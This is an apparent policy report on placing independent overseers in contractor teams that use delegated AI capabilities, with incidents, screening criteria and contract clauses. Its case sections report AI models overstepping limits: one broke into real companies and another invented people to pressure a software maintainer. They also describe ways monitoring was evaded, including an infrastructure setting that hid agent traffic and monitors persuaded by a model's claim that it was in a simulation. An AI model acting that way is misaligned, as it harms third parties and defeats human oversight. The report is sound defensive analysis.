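# Independent oversight of contractor teams that hold delegated AI capabilities

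## What delegated AI capabilities are and why local leaders can capture them

AI developers and governments sometimes let other organisations use AI in ways that ordinary customers cannot. A firm that tests computer security may receive a model that writes working attack code on request. A defence supplier may run a model on its own machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used. Independent oversight here means placing a person inside or alongside such a team to monitor how it uses the AI. That person answers to someone other than the team's boss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that nuclear power, banking and meat production already have inspectors on the premises. The first comparable placement at a leading AI developer began only in March 2026.

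In this report, the delegating body is the developer, company or government that hands over the capability and stays answerable for its use. The contractor team uses the capability under its own managers. It may be an outside firm, a subsidiary, or a unit that formally belongs to the delegating body but runs itself. The local leader runs the team day to day and controls its staff, information and working conditions. The overseer works among the team but answers to an inspectorate, the outside organisation that employs, assigns, supports and checks overseers.

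A delegated capability is access that ordinary customers do not have. The clearest example is access to a model without safeguards. Developers train their commercial models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, but they also keep "helpful-only" versions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that developers design these versions to comply with any request. Outside evaluators have worked with such models because a refusal shows little about what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Another example is access to an unreleased model. An evaluator might receive the model shortly before launch, or it might be an internal system that the developer never intends to sell.

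Weights are the numbers produced by training that make up the model itself. A contractor with a copy, say on a closed government network, can run the model, retrain it and remove its refusals, and the developer's records may not show any of it. An AI agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A subsidiary might run a fleet of thousands of agents at once to write and test software. Each agent may be no more capable than the one a customer can rent, but the fleet matters because it can do a large amount of work in a week and people read little of it.

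### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the party that hires a principal and the party that does the work an agent, which in this sense does not mean an AI agent. The arrangement goes wrong when the two want different things and the agent knows something the principal cannot easily check. For example, a builder can save money by installing thinner insulation than the homeowner paid for, and the homeowner cannot see inside the finished wall to check.

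Suppose a developer gives a security firm a helpful-only model so that the firm can attack a client's network with the client's permission. The developer gets a report at the end, but the firm's engineers know which networks the model touched, how many runs went astray and who borrowed whose password. Payment by results, the usual remedy, does little good because the worst result, an intrusion at a third company, may come to light months later or never. What the developer learns depends largely on the local leader, who approves the report and decides who talks to the client and how long the team keeps its logs.

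Kwon and Casper describe the same imbalance one level up, between governments and AI developers. When a company sells a product, regulators can learn about it from users' complaints, press coverage and rivals' analysis. A system used only inside the company produces none of these signals, so regulators cannot reliably find out that it exists, let alone how staff use it. A developer that delegates a capability to a contractor is in roughly the regulator's position. It can see more if the contractor reaches the model through the developer's own servers, where every request can be logged, and it can see least once the weights are held outside its own systems.

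### Fewer people in a position to refuse

None of this is unique to AI, but AI reduces the number of people involved. A manager who wanted to break into a hundred companies once had to recruit skilled staff, and every recruit could refuse, resign or talk. The law relies on this. Contributors to Lawfare, discussing unlawful orders from a president, cite the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith's view that the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates is a powerful check on officials. They add that nobody can meaningfully punish an AI "henchman". *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that government AI agents may be much more likely than human officials to follow unlawful orders unless their designers build them to obey the law.

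AI already does much of this work. Around the start of 2026, Kwon and Casper reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code. Coding is only part of the work, but a leader with a large fleet of AI systems may need only two or three people who understand what the systems are doing, and can choose those people for their loyalty.

Some experimental evidence suggests that replacing colleagues with AI removes people who might refuse dishonest instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to write instructions for someone else to report die rolls, with higher reports earning more money. A second experiment used a tax declaration. Other volunteers and four language models then received the instructions. The humans carried out only about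 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die-roll task.

The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all now several generations old, and current models may refuse more often than these figures suggest. The human agents were strangers on the internet with a few cents at stake, and an employee whose boss controls the next promotion may well refuse less often than they did. But the models in the experiment also had their ordinary safeguards, and a helpful-only model has almost none. The remedy that worked best was a flat prohibition at the end of the user's instructions, but in a contractor team the user is the leader or someone the leader pays, who could leave the prohibition out.

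However, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. Agents produce transcripts, unlike a private conversation between people. This helps overseers if they can get the transcripts without asking the leader for them.

### Carelessness, misuse by staff and misuse by the leader

Oversight of a contractor team has to guard against three dangers, and an arrangement that works well against one may be useless against another.

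Carelessness is the most familiar problem. Someone misconfigures a test machine or writes a sloppy prompt, and an AI agent reaches a system it should never have touched, as happened in several incidents in 2026. The leader did not want this and will usually help to fix it, though perhaps not quickly if the fix delays a paying job. Technical tests and prompt reporting of accidents can deal with most of this problem, and an overseer is useful mainly for catching mistakes that others missed.

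Staff misuse occurs when an employee uses the capability for private ends, for instance by using a model without safeguards to target a former employer. Kwon and Casper observe that people with access to a system's configuration can redirect it towards harmful goals without altering the model. The leader normally helps to prevent this too. Restricted permissions, access logs and a rule that two people must approve sensitive runs all help, and the team can operate them itself.

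Those same controls fail when the leader orders the misuse, because the leader appoints the people who read the logs, can grant exceptions to the two-person rule, and can describe any misuse that comes to light as a configuration error. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) considers the large-scale version, in which a few people inside an AI company use its most advanced systems to gather power that nobody outside detects or constrains. A contractor's leader would more likely be after money or a rival's secrets. In both cases, a check is useful only if the leader does not control it.

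A leader can also get agents to break rules without ordering them to. In another part of their study, Köbis and colleagues had people either report die rolls themselves or set a machine's dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 95 percent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest, but only about 15 percent of those who used the dial chose full accuracy. People who would not lie themselves were willing to set a goal that led the machine to report falsely. An overseer who searches a leader's messages for an instruction to break the rules may therefore find only an ambitious goal, and has to ask what the agents did to meet it.

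### How an overseer comes to serve the team

Placing an overseer in the team creates a second principal-agent problem, because the inspectorate hires the overseer but cannot see everything the overseer sees. The team's leader has a reason to buy the overseer's loyalty. If an honest report would cost the team a ten-million-dollar contract, the team gains from any favour that buys the overseer's silence for less. The process by which an overseer comes to serve the team's interests is called capture, a term from the study of government regulators.

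Material capture works through self-interest. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, lists the standard mechanisms: bribes, an agency's dependence on the firms it regulates for funding, pressure through friendly legislators, and the prospect of a better-paid job in the industry. Fees can lead to capture even when no individual is corrupt. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former American bank regulator, was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and it seemed to Kwak to court them as customers by promising lax treatment. A contractor team that picks and pays its own overseer would create the same incentive on a smaller scale.

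Cultural capture requires neither payment nor bad faith. Kwak argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as their own kind, look up to, or know socially. The psychology behind this is fairly solid. In experiments, volunteers sorted into arbitrary groups treat fellow members more generously and trust them more, and Swiss officer trainees showed the same favour to members of their own randomly formed platoons. Even minor marks of status can affect how people are treated. People who won a "star" after a trivia quiz received better offers in an unrelated bargaining game.

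Kwak also describes a visit by staff of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to a large bank in 2010. The bank's own regulator kept a group of employees on site, and one of them said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had introduced himself, thinking the employee was one of the visitors.

Depending on the team for information can also lead to capture. An overseer who relies on the team to explain its systems learns the team's reasons along with the facts, and may have no independent basis for doubting either. This can happen quickly. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a supervisor at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York told a review of the bank's conduct before the financial crisis, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked the professor who led the review to remove the remark, but he refused.

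That is one person's impression, however, and Kwak acknowledges that cultural capture is hard to prove. A lenient regulator may simply have found the industry's arguments persuasive, and a bad outcome does not show that the decision behind it was corrupt or even foolish. The US Environmental Protection Agency is a counterexample of sorts, since scholars often cite it as an agency that industry has not captured. One explanation is that people who join it already think of themselves as protectors of the environment.

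How much of this applies to AI is a matter of judgement, because placements at AI developers are too new and too short to have a track record. The social pressure could well be worse than in banking. A contractor team may have twenty members where a bank has thousands, so the overseer eats lunch with the people a report would harm. The overseer probably trained in the same field and may admire the leader's work. But a small contractor cannot offer Wall Street's salaries or prestige, and the delegating body can take the capability away from the contractor's leader.

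### What different kinds of oversight can see

Auditors, internal safety teams and automated monitoring can watch a contractor team in addition to an overseer, and each catches problems that the others miss.

| | Who receives the findings | What it shows well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | An inspectorate outside the team | Daily practice, informal talk, mismatches between records and work | Meetings and systems closed to the overseer; anything a captured overseer prefers not to notice |
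| Auditor | A board, or the client that ordered the audit | Whether controls exist and worked over a set period | Events between audits; matters nobody wrote down |
| Internal safety team | The team's own managers | Technical detail and the history of past decisions | Little, but its members risk their jobs by reporting the leader |
| Automated monitoring | Whoever sets it up and reads the alerts | Large volumes of activity on the channels it covers | Traffic on other channels, spoken instructions, human motives |

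The boundary between auditor and insider is less sharp than it looks in the table. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as part of the company but reporting directly to the board, with a right in principle to see everything. Reporting to the board protects auditors from middle management, but it helps less in a small contractor firm whose leader also chairs the board. Auditors also mostly work to a plan, perhaps yearly or quarterly, though continuous auditing exists. A leader who knows the plan can put things in order before an audit.

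An internal safety team usually understands the systems best. Stix and colleagues propose that AI companies set up a dedicated team to supervise how staff use their most advanced models, with a separate board above it. Such a team may guard against carelessness and misuse by staff better than any outsider could. But its members have no safe place to report what they know about misuse by the leader, which is one reason to have an overseer they can talk to.

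Agent fleets need automated monitoring because people cannot read fast enough. After one incident at OpenAI in 2026, outside investigators faced about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Monitoring also depends on the infrastructure that feeds it. According to Charnock and colleagues, an embedded tester at Anthropic found that changing a single setting caused the company's systems to mislabel agent traffic, making it much less likely to be monitored. The flaw was hard to spot without inside knowledge of the infrastructure, which both a local leader and the engineers who would make the change have.

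The best argument for having an evaluator on site is that they can learn things the company does not formally report. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell an on-site evaluator things they would not put through formal channels, including worries they have not raised with management. The evaluator can also compare what the company reports with what people actually do. But staff confide in people they like and trust, so an overseer whom everyone avoids will learn little more than an auditor would. Overseers who befriend staff risk losing those friendships when they write the report.

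An overseer who tests a model over the internet avoids office friendships, but sees the model's answers and almost nothing of the team. Remote access to sensitive systems also gives thieves another way in, so it is safer for the overseer to work on site. A delegating body that wants to know what its contractor is doing will probably have to accept an overseer who works close to the team, and then negotiate the terms, starting with who pays the overseer and how soon that person is rotated out.

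## Deciding which teams need an overseer inside them

Few delegating bodies could afford an overseer in every contractor team, and the number of teams is growing. In October 2026 Anthropic merged two schemes that gave outside security teams its models with fewer safeguards. The new Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The Defense tier covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. The Red Team tier, which only organisations can join, adds attacks on a client's systems with the client's permission. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight systems. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of this tier.

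Keeping such models away from outsiders would mean giving up useful work. Partners in Project Glasswing, one of the earlier schemes, found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. So a delegating body has to choose which teams to watch from the inside. Two cases from 2026 can help with that choice, partly because an overseer would probably have done little good in either.

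### The Mythos Preview leak

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners, such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco. Members of a private Discord group that looks for unreleased AI models were using it the same day. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* summarises Bloomberg's original report. One member was an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's login together with information leaked from Mercor, an AI training company. They reportedly built simple websites with the model and attacked nobody. Bloomberg's source said the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models.

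Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". On 22 April, while the investigation was still open, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported that the company had found no sign that the activity went beyond that vendor's environment. A day later Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the unauthorized group still had access.

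An overseer at the vendor's office would probably have missed this, because the contractor had a genuine login and the others were presumably at home. With luck, the overseer might have overheard someone talking about it. A login that works only on the vendor's own machines would have been a better safeguard, as would an alert when one account's activity suddenly looks like that of several people. The worst part of the story, if it is right, is that outsiders were still using a restricted model after a journalist had seen them demonstrate it. Revoking the vendor's credentials would have done more to stop this than any overseer.

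This also seems to have been misuse by staff, since nothing in the reports suggests that the vendor's leader knew.

### Irregular and the three developers

The other case came to light because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic then began searching its own records for similar incidents on 23 July, and the search covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents. It notified the contractor and began contacting the victims on 27 July, then published its findings on 30 July.

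The contractor was Irregular, a security-testing firm in Tel Aviv. Its environment contained simulated networks, and each model had to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds for the public, but they kept their safety training and so were not helpful-only models. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

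In six runs, models entered the real systems of three organisations. In four, the model attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model put harmful software online, which ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it about an hour later. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

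The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so they went unnoticed for up to three months. The two victims that Anthropic reached first had not noticed either. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January in an environment built by the same partner. The July search had missed it. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI and had been asked to investigate. That is a small point in favour of outside scrutiny. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious.

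News reports soon correctly linked Irregular to incidents at three developers. OpenAI (2026) named the firm in a statement on 4 August. Irregular had told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model, also supposedly cut off from the internet, had broken into a real website whose address matched a fictional target. Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator had given the Meta model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports this and adds that an Irregular spokesperson attributed the Meta incident to the same fault as Anthropic's. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario.

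ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* overstated Irregular's role by saying that every incident revealed so far involved the firm's environment. The Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own environment.

A technically able overseer on site might have found the fault in an afternoon by asking for proof that the internet was off. Anyone else who ran that test could have found it too, but neither company's engineers had run it. Without the test, an overseer would have had to notice a handful of bad runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours, among a great many that looked much the same. Anthropic already had the transcripts but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of them after the fact, so an overseer would have been an expensive substitute for reading them.

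Automated reading can also miss problems. Anthropic tested newer monitors on the old transcripts, and those able to block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. But some monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. People may accept the same argument, but an overseer could at least check the network.

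### The rules Anthropic then set for outside testers

Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. On 31 August it announced that the tests had resumed under a set of practices described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices.

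By default, tests must run in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model itself. The tester must verify this before every evaluation. Beforehand, the tester should also have the model look for ways out, under close human supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution, because models given an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere. The prompt must state which systems the model may touch and phrase the limits as orders. For example, it should say "You should not access the internet" rather than that there is no internet, because the order still applies if someone has left the connection open. A monitor must watch each run live, end it if the model leaves the permitted area, and alert a person.

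These are sensible safeguards against carelessness, and they address what went wrong. They would do much less to guard against a dishonest leader, because the testing firm verifies the environment, writes the prompt and runs the monitor. None of them requires a person in the firm who answers to someone outside it. But Anthropic promised in July to vet its vendors more strictly, and it may check more than it has published. ComplexDiscovery notes that the contract terms between Irregular and its customers are not public.

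### Evaluators hold delegated capabilities too

Organisations that test AI may need inspecting too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is a trusted partner of several developers and can have their filters switched off, and it had an accident of its own in July 2026.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise using seven models. The institute had left internet access on so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. Between 25 and 28 July, models in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

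AISI's security staff noticed odd data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and the institute stopped every run within about an hour, which compares well with the months Irregular took. The security staff were separate from the people running the test and used general monitoring that nobody had designed for the purpose. OpenAI did not learn that its model was involved until 3 August, six days later.

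Of the three cases, this is the only one in which an overseer might have made a difference beforehand. Nobody knew about Irregular's open connection, which was a mistake, but AISI chose to have one, and anyone in the planning meetings, including a resident outsider, could have questioned that choice. AISI conceded that it had once judged the risk acceptable and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. But it also described its settings as common practice in the field, and an overseer from the same field might well have thought them normal.

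AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and that it was resuming most of its work. An inspectorate that borrows staff from such a body, or tests models itself, should go through the same screening as any contractor.

### A screening procedure

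A delegating body can use four questions to decide which teams need an overseer inside them. Nobody has tested a screen like this on AI contractors, so the cut-offs are a matter of judgement.

| Question | An overseer is probably unnecessary if | An overseer is probably worth the cost if |
|---|---|---|
| What could the team do in a week if its leader turned? | Little more than a customer of the public model could | Break into many organisations, or do harm that nobody can undo |
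| How many people would have to agree? | Ten or more, some of them outside the leader's control | One to three, all of whom the leader pays |
| Does the delegating body hold the logs? | Yes, and it reads them and can tell permitted work from forbidden work | No, or permitted and forbidden work look alike in them |
| How fast can it cut off access? | Within about an hour, from its own end | In days, or never, because the team has the weights |

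The question about a week is meant to get a concrete answer, because "cyber risk" is too vague to act on. A usable answer gives the number of sessions the team can run in a week, the kinds of system it could attack and whether the victims could recover. The Irregular runs took about a day each, so a week is long enough for a fleet of agents to do serious damage. If the team could do no more harm than an ordinary customer, the screening can stop there.

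The people who matter are those who can start a session, those who would see the results and those who could refuse without losing their jobs. The organisation chart is a poor guide to how many there are.

Holding a team's logs is of little use unless someone reads them. Anthropic held the transcripts in the Irregular case and still took months to find the problem. Even careful reading may not show whether an attack was authorised, because a transcript of an authorised attack on a client looks much like a transcript of a crime, and the letter of permission that distinguishes them is in the contractor's files.

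Any estimate of how quickly a developer can remove a team's access should include the time it takes to decide to do so. A developer may be able to disable a login in a minute but spend a week arguing over whether to offend a valued partner. It is worth agreeing in advance who can give the order, and practising the removal once or twice a year.

If a team looks dangerous on the first question, the delegating body should try to improve the other three answers with measures cheaper than an overseer, then go through the questions again. An overseer is needed for any remaining danger that only the leader's honesty prevents.

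### Cheaper measures

Hosting the model centrally usually helps most, because the developer can log every request and shut off access remotely. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* recounts that in June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company suspended access to them. Anthropic could not have suspended access to copies on its customers' machines. But the Mythos Preview leak showed that someone with a borrowed login can get around access restrictions.

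Central hosting also worries contractors whose clients want secrecy. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic now offers a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. That may be a fair compromise for a bank, but if a contractor has a dangerous model, a developer that keeps no transcripts cannot go back through months of them when it learns of a new problem. The SC Media commentary argues that clients should be able to find out, months later, whether their tests passed through a faulty setup, which requires somebody to keep the records.

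Two-person approval takes few resources, but a leader who employs both people can bypass it. The delegating body can prevent this by employing the second person itself and having them contact the client directly before approving. This works for whole jobs, but there are far too many single sessions to approve each one this way.

A delegating body can also split a capability so that no single team has all of it. One firm might look for flaws in a client's software while a separately owned firm tests whether an attacker could use them. A leader who wanted to misuse the whole process would then need an accomplice at the other firm, but this protection disappears if the same person owns both. Splitting also slows the work and requires the firms to pass sensitive findings between them, which creates a new opportunity for leaks.

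A milder version gives each team only what its work requires. The tiers of the Cyber Verification Program roughly do this. Voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 apply the same idea to AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, AI agents should reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. The agencies also recommend having independent auditors assess the controls.

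### An invented contractor

Suppose a firm called Larkfield tests the security of banks and hospitals. It has 40 staff. Each month it takes on about 30 jobs and runs about 20,000 sessions on a model without cyber safeguards. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the developer keeps the transcripts. Larkfield runs the tools that carry out the attacks and holds its clients' letters of permission. Its founder owns most of the company, runs it day to day and can start sessions personally.

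Twenty thousand sessions a month is about 4,600 a week. If the founder diverted one in a hundred, 46 a week would be hidden among thousands of legitimate attacks. In Irregular's environment, it took only six runs for models to enter three organisations by accident. Larkfield looks dangerous on the first question because 46 deliberate attempts could do a good deal of harm.

Larkfield does badly on people, because its founder could misuse its AI access alone or with one engineer. It does somewhat better on logs, because the developer holds the transcripts but cannot tell from them which targets had agreed to be attacked. It does fairly well on speed, because the developer could shut it out within an hour if it had a reason to, although that would not recover any data or passwords already stolen.

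The developer can also add two cheaper measures. First, one of its employees can easily approve 30 jobs a month, ringing each client to confirm the targets. Approving every session would be impractical, because there are about 950 each working day, and at two minutes apiece they would keep four people busy full time. Second, the developer can insist that Larkfield's attack tools connect only through a gateway run by someone outside Larkfield, which blocks every address not on the approved list. With both measures in place, the founder can no longer simply direct the model to attack a stranger.

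But the founder could still sell a hospital's weaknesses to a criminal before the hospital fixed them. A convincing fake client might get through the approval process. After an accident, the founder might tell staff to keep quiet because the contract was up for renewal. Little of this would appear in the transcripts, but people at Larkfield would probably know about some of it. Larkfield therefore needs an overseer, who should spend most of their time on clients, findings and conversations with staff, since machines can do most of the session monitoring.

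The answer depends heavily on the type of access. If Larkfield used the ordinary public model, the screening would stop at the first question, and the developer would not need to pay for an overseer. If Larkfield held the weights on its own machines, the developer could not see or end the sessions, so it would need an overseer inside the firm even if Larkfield ran only a few hundred sessions a month.

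## The authority to place an overseer: contracts, pledges and laws

Larkfield's founder controls the firm and can refuse to let an overseer in. The developer can insist on one only if a contract with Larkfield, a public pledge or a law gives it the authority. As of December 2026, a contract is by far the most useful of these, because the pledges and laws mostly bind companies that train the largest models, and Larkfield only uses such a model.

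### Defence contracts as a working model

The US government has for decades placed inspectors in its suppliers' factories under its contracts with them. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, its rulebook for purchasing, has long contained a standard inspection clause for goods bought at a fixed price. Under this clause, the government may inspect and test the goods wherever and whenever practicable, including while the supplier is making them. The supplier must keep inspection records, show them to the government, and give inspectors the facilities and help they need at no extra charge. It must also require its subcontractors to help inspectors who visit them. In return, the government must not unduly delay the work.

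The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), part of the Pentagon, provides many of the inspectors. At the largest plants, such as Lockheed Martin's fighter-jet factory in Fort Worth, its staff have permanent offices, though the plant manager neither employs nor pays them. The inspectors watch production, check parts and read the supplier's records. When they find a fault, they issue a corrective action request, which may be a note about something a supervisor can fix on the spot or a formal warning that could cost the supplier money.

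A right to be in the plant does not guarantee good inspection. In *Quality Assurance Assessment of the F-35 Lightning II Program* (2013), the Pentagon's inspector general found that the F-35 fighter programme office had not ensured that DCMA's oversight was adequate or that Lockheed Martin passed its quality requirements on to subcontractors.

With few changes, the defence clause would work for placing an overseer at an AI contractor, but the leverage behind it may differ. The Pentagon is the customer, so it can reject the goods and stop paying. A developer is in the same position with a firm like Irregular, which tests models on its behalf. Larkfield, however, pays the developer, so the developer's leverage is that Larkfield needs the model for its 30 jobs a month. That leverage is strong unless a rival offers a similar model without an overseer.

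### Clauses for an AI contractor

The inspection clause should let the developer place a person from an outside inspectorate at any site where staff use the model, whenever it is running. Commercial contracts often promise "reasonable access on reasonable notice", and Larkfield's founder could argue for weeks about what is reasonable.

The same duties have to bind subcontractors. The Mythos Preview leak reportedly came through a vendor's systems and one contractor's login, and Larkfield might well send work to freelancers in a busy month. The contract should forbid Larkfield from sharing its access with anyone who has not signed the same terms. Those terms should also let the developer enforce them directly, so that it does not have to rely on Larkfield to act against its own subcontractor. Someone should ask for the signed copies and read them, which the F-35 programme office seems to have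 neglected to do.

The contract should list by name the records that only Larkfield holds, such as the logs of its attack tools, its clients' letters of permission and the dates it told clients about their weaknesses, because a founder could claim that a general phrase like "relevant records" excludes them. As staff create these records, copies should go to storage outside Larkfield's control and stay there for at least a year, since Anthropic found its fourth incident about seven months after it happened. The contract should also give Larkfield a deadline, perhaps 24 hours, for telling the developer about any accident.

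A suspension clause should let the developer cut off access on suspicion, without first proving that Larkfield broke the contract. Similarly, a stop-work order under a federal contract can halt a supplier's work for 90 days, though the government may have to cover the extra costs if it then lets the work continue. The developer could offer to refund fees after a mistaken suspension, which would make the clause easier for Larkfield to accept. Paying for Larkfield's lost profits as well would be unwise, because fear of a large bill might make the developer hesitate to suspend access.

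These rights also have to remain in force during a dispute, because a founder with something to hide may accuse the developer of breaking the contract first, declare it over and remove the overseer. Under federal rules, a supplier must generally keep working during a dispute, and the usual audit clause keeps records open to inspection for three years after final payment, or until any related litigation ends. An AI contract could similarly let the overseer stay during a dispute and keep the records open for two or three years after the contract ends.

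If Larkfield's founder objects anyway, a court might take months to order the overseer's admission. It is quicker to agree beforehand that refusing the overseer entry automatically suspends access to the model. This works only if the developer hosts the model. If a contractor will hold the weights, the overseer should be in place before the developer hands them over. Classified contracts are even harder, because the government may decide who can enter the building.

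A subsidiary is a separate company, so it can sign the same contract. If its managers refuse to honour the contract, the parent can usually replace them. A unit inside the developer cannot sign one, because a company cannot make a contract with itself. The overseer's authority over such a unit has to come from a resolution of the developer's board, and the head of the unit should have no power to change that resolution.

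### The White House accord and other pledges

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company is to have internal controls on its models and an internal team that checks whether the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator is then to make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board is to receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

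The accord has no legal force. It sets out what companies "should" do, as Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, and Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

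Contractors have promised nothing. The accord covers "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", meaning the most advanced models, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the developers promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A Claude model is still Anthropic's when Irregular runs it, so the auditor arguably ought to look at Irregular too. A developer could choose a narrower reading, however, and nobody has the power to overrule it.

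Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders will soon be able to see which companies have hired an auditor, and can then ask whether the auditor's work covers contractors.

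According to Eastland, Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to using independent evaluators. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the chief executives of both companies have also called for outside evaluators with very broad access inside every frontier company. Anthropic has since hosted an embedded tester and agreed terms with METR. But an evaluator in Anthropic's offices has no right to enter Irregular's offices in Tel Aviv unless Irregular's contract gives Anthropic a right of entry that it can share with the evaluator.

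A pledge therefore cannot make a contractor accept an overseer if it objects. It may help when the developer is reluctant, because employees, customers and journalists can ask why a company that promised independent checks has none at the contractor running its least restricted models.

### Laws in force and proposed

The state laws apply to large developers. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It will require them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 has imposed similar duties since January 2026 but allows 15 days for most incident reports. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law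 to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

Larkfield trains no frontier models and earns far less than $500 million, so the duties do not apply to it. They may not apply to a developer's subsidiary either. California counts affiliates' revenue in deciding whether a developer is large, but this does not place the duties on an affiliate that only uses the model.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Does it reach a contractor or subsidiary? |
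|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Not directly, though an auditor could ask how the developer supervises contractors |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Only if the firm is itself a large developer |
| California SB 53 | In force | Only if the firm itself trains frontier models |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; the state must set up both schemes during 2027 | They regulate verifiers and auditors |
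| California's November recommendations | Not law | Mainly developers, but whistleblower protection would extend to contractors |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force; code voluntary | Only if the firm trains a model or modifies one heavily |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House of Representatives | Audits would examine the developer's controls over contractors, and emergency orders could bind them |
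| Amodei's proposal | Published in November | Addressed to frontier developers |

California has come closest to requiring evaluators on site. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a scheme for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) then gave officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations. It also directed them to consult experts on whether the state should make large developers "embed designated independent verification organizations onsite in their labs".

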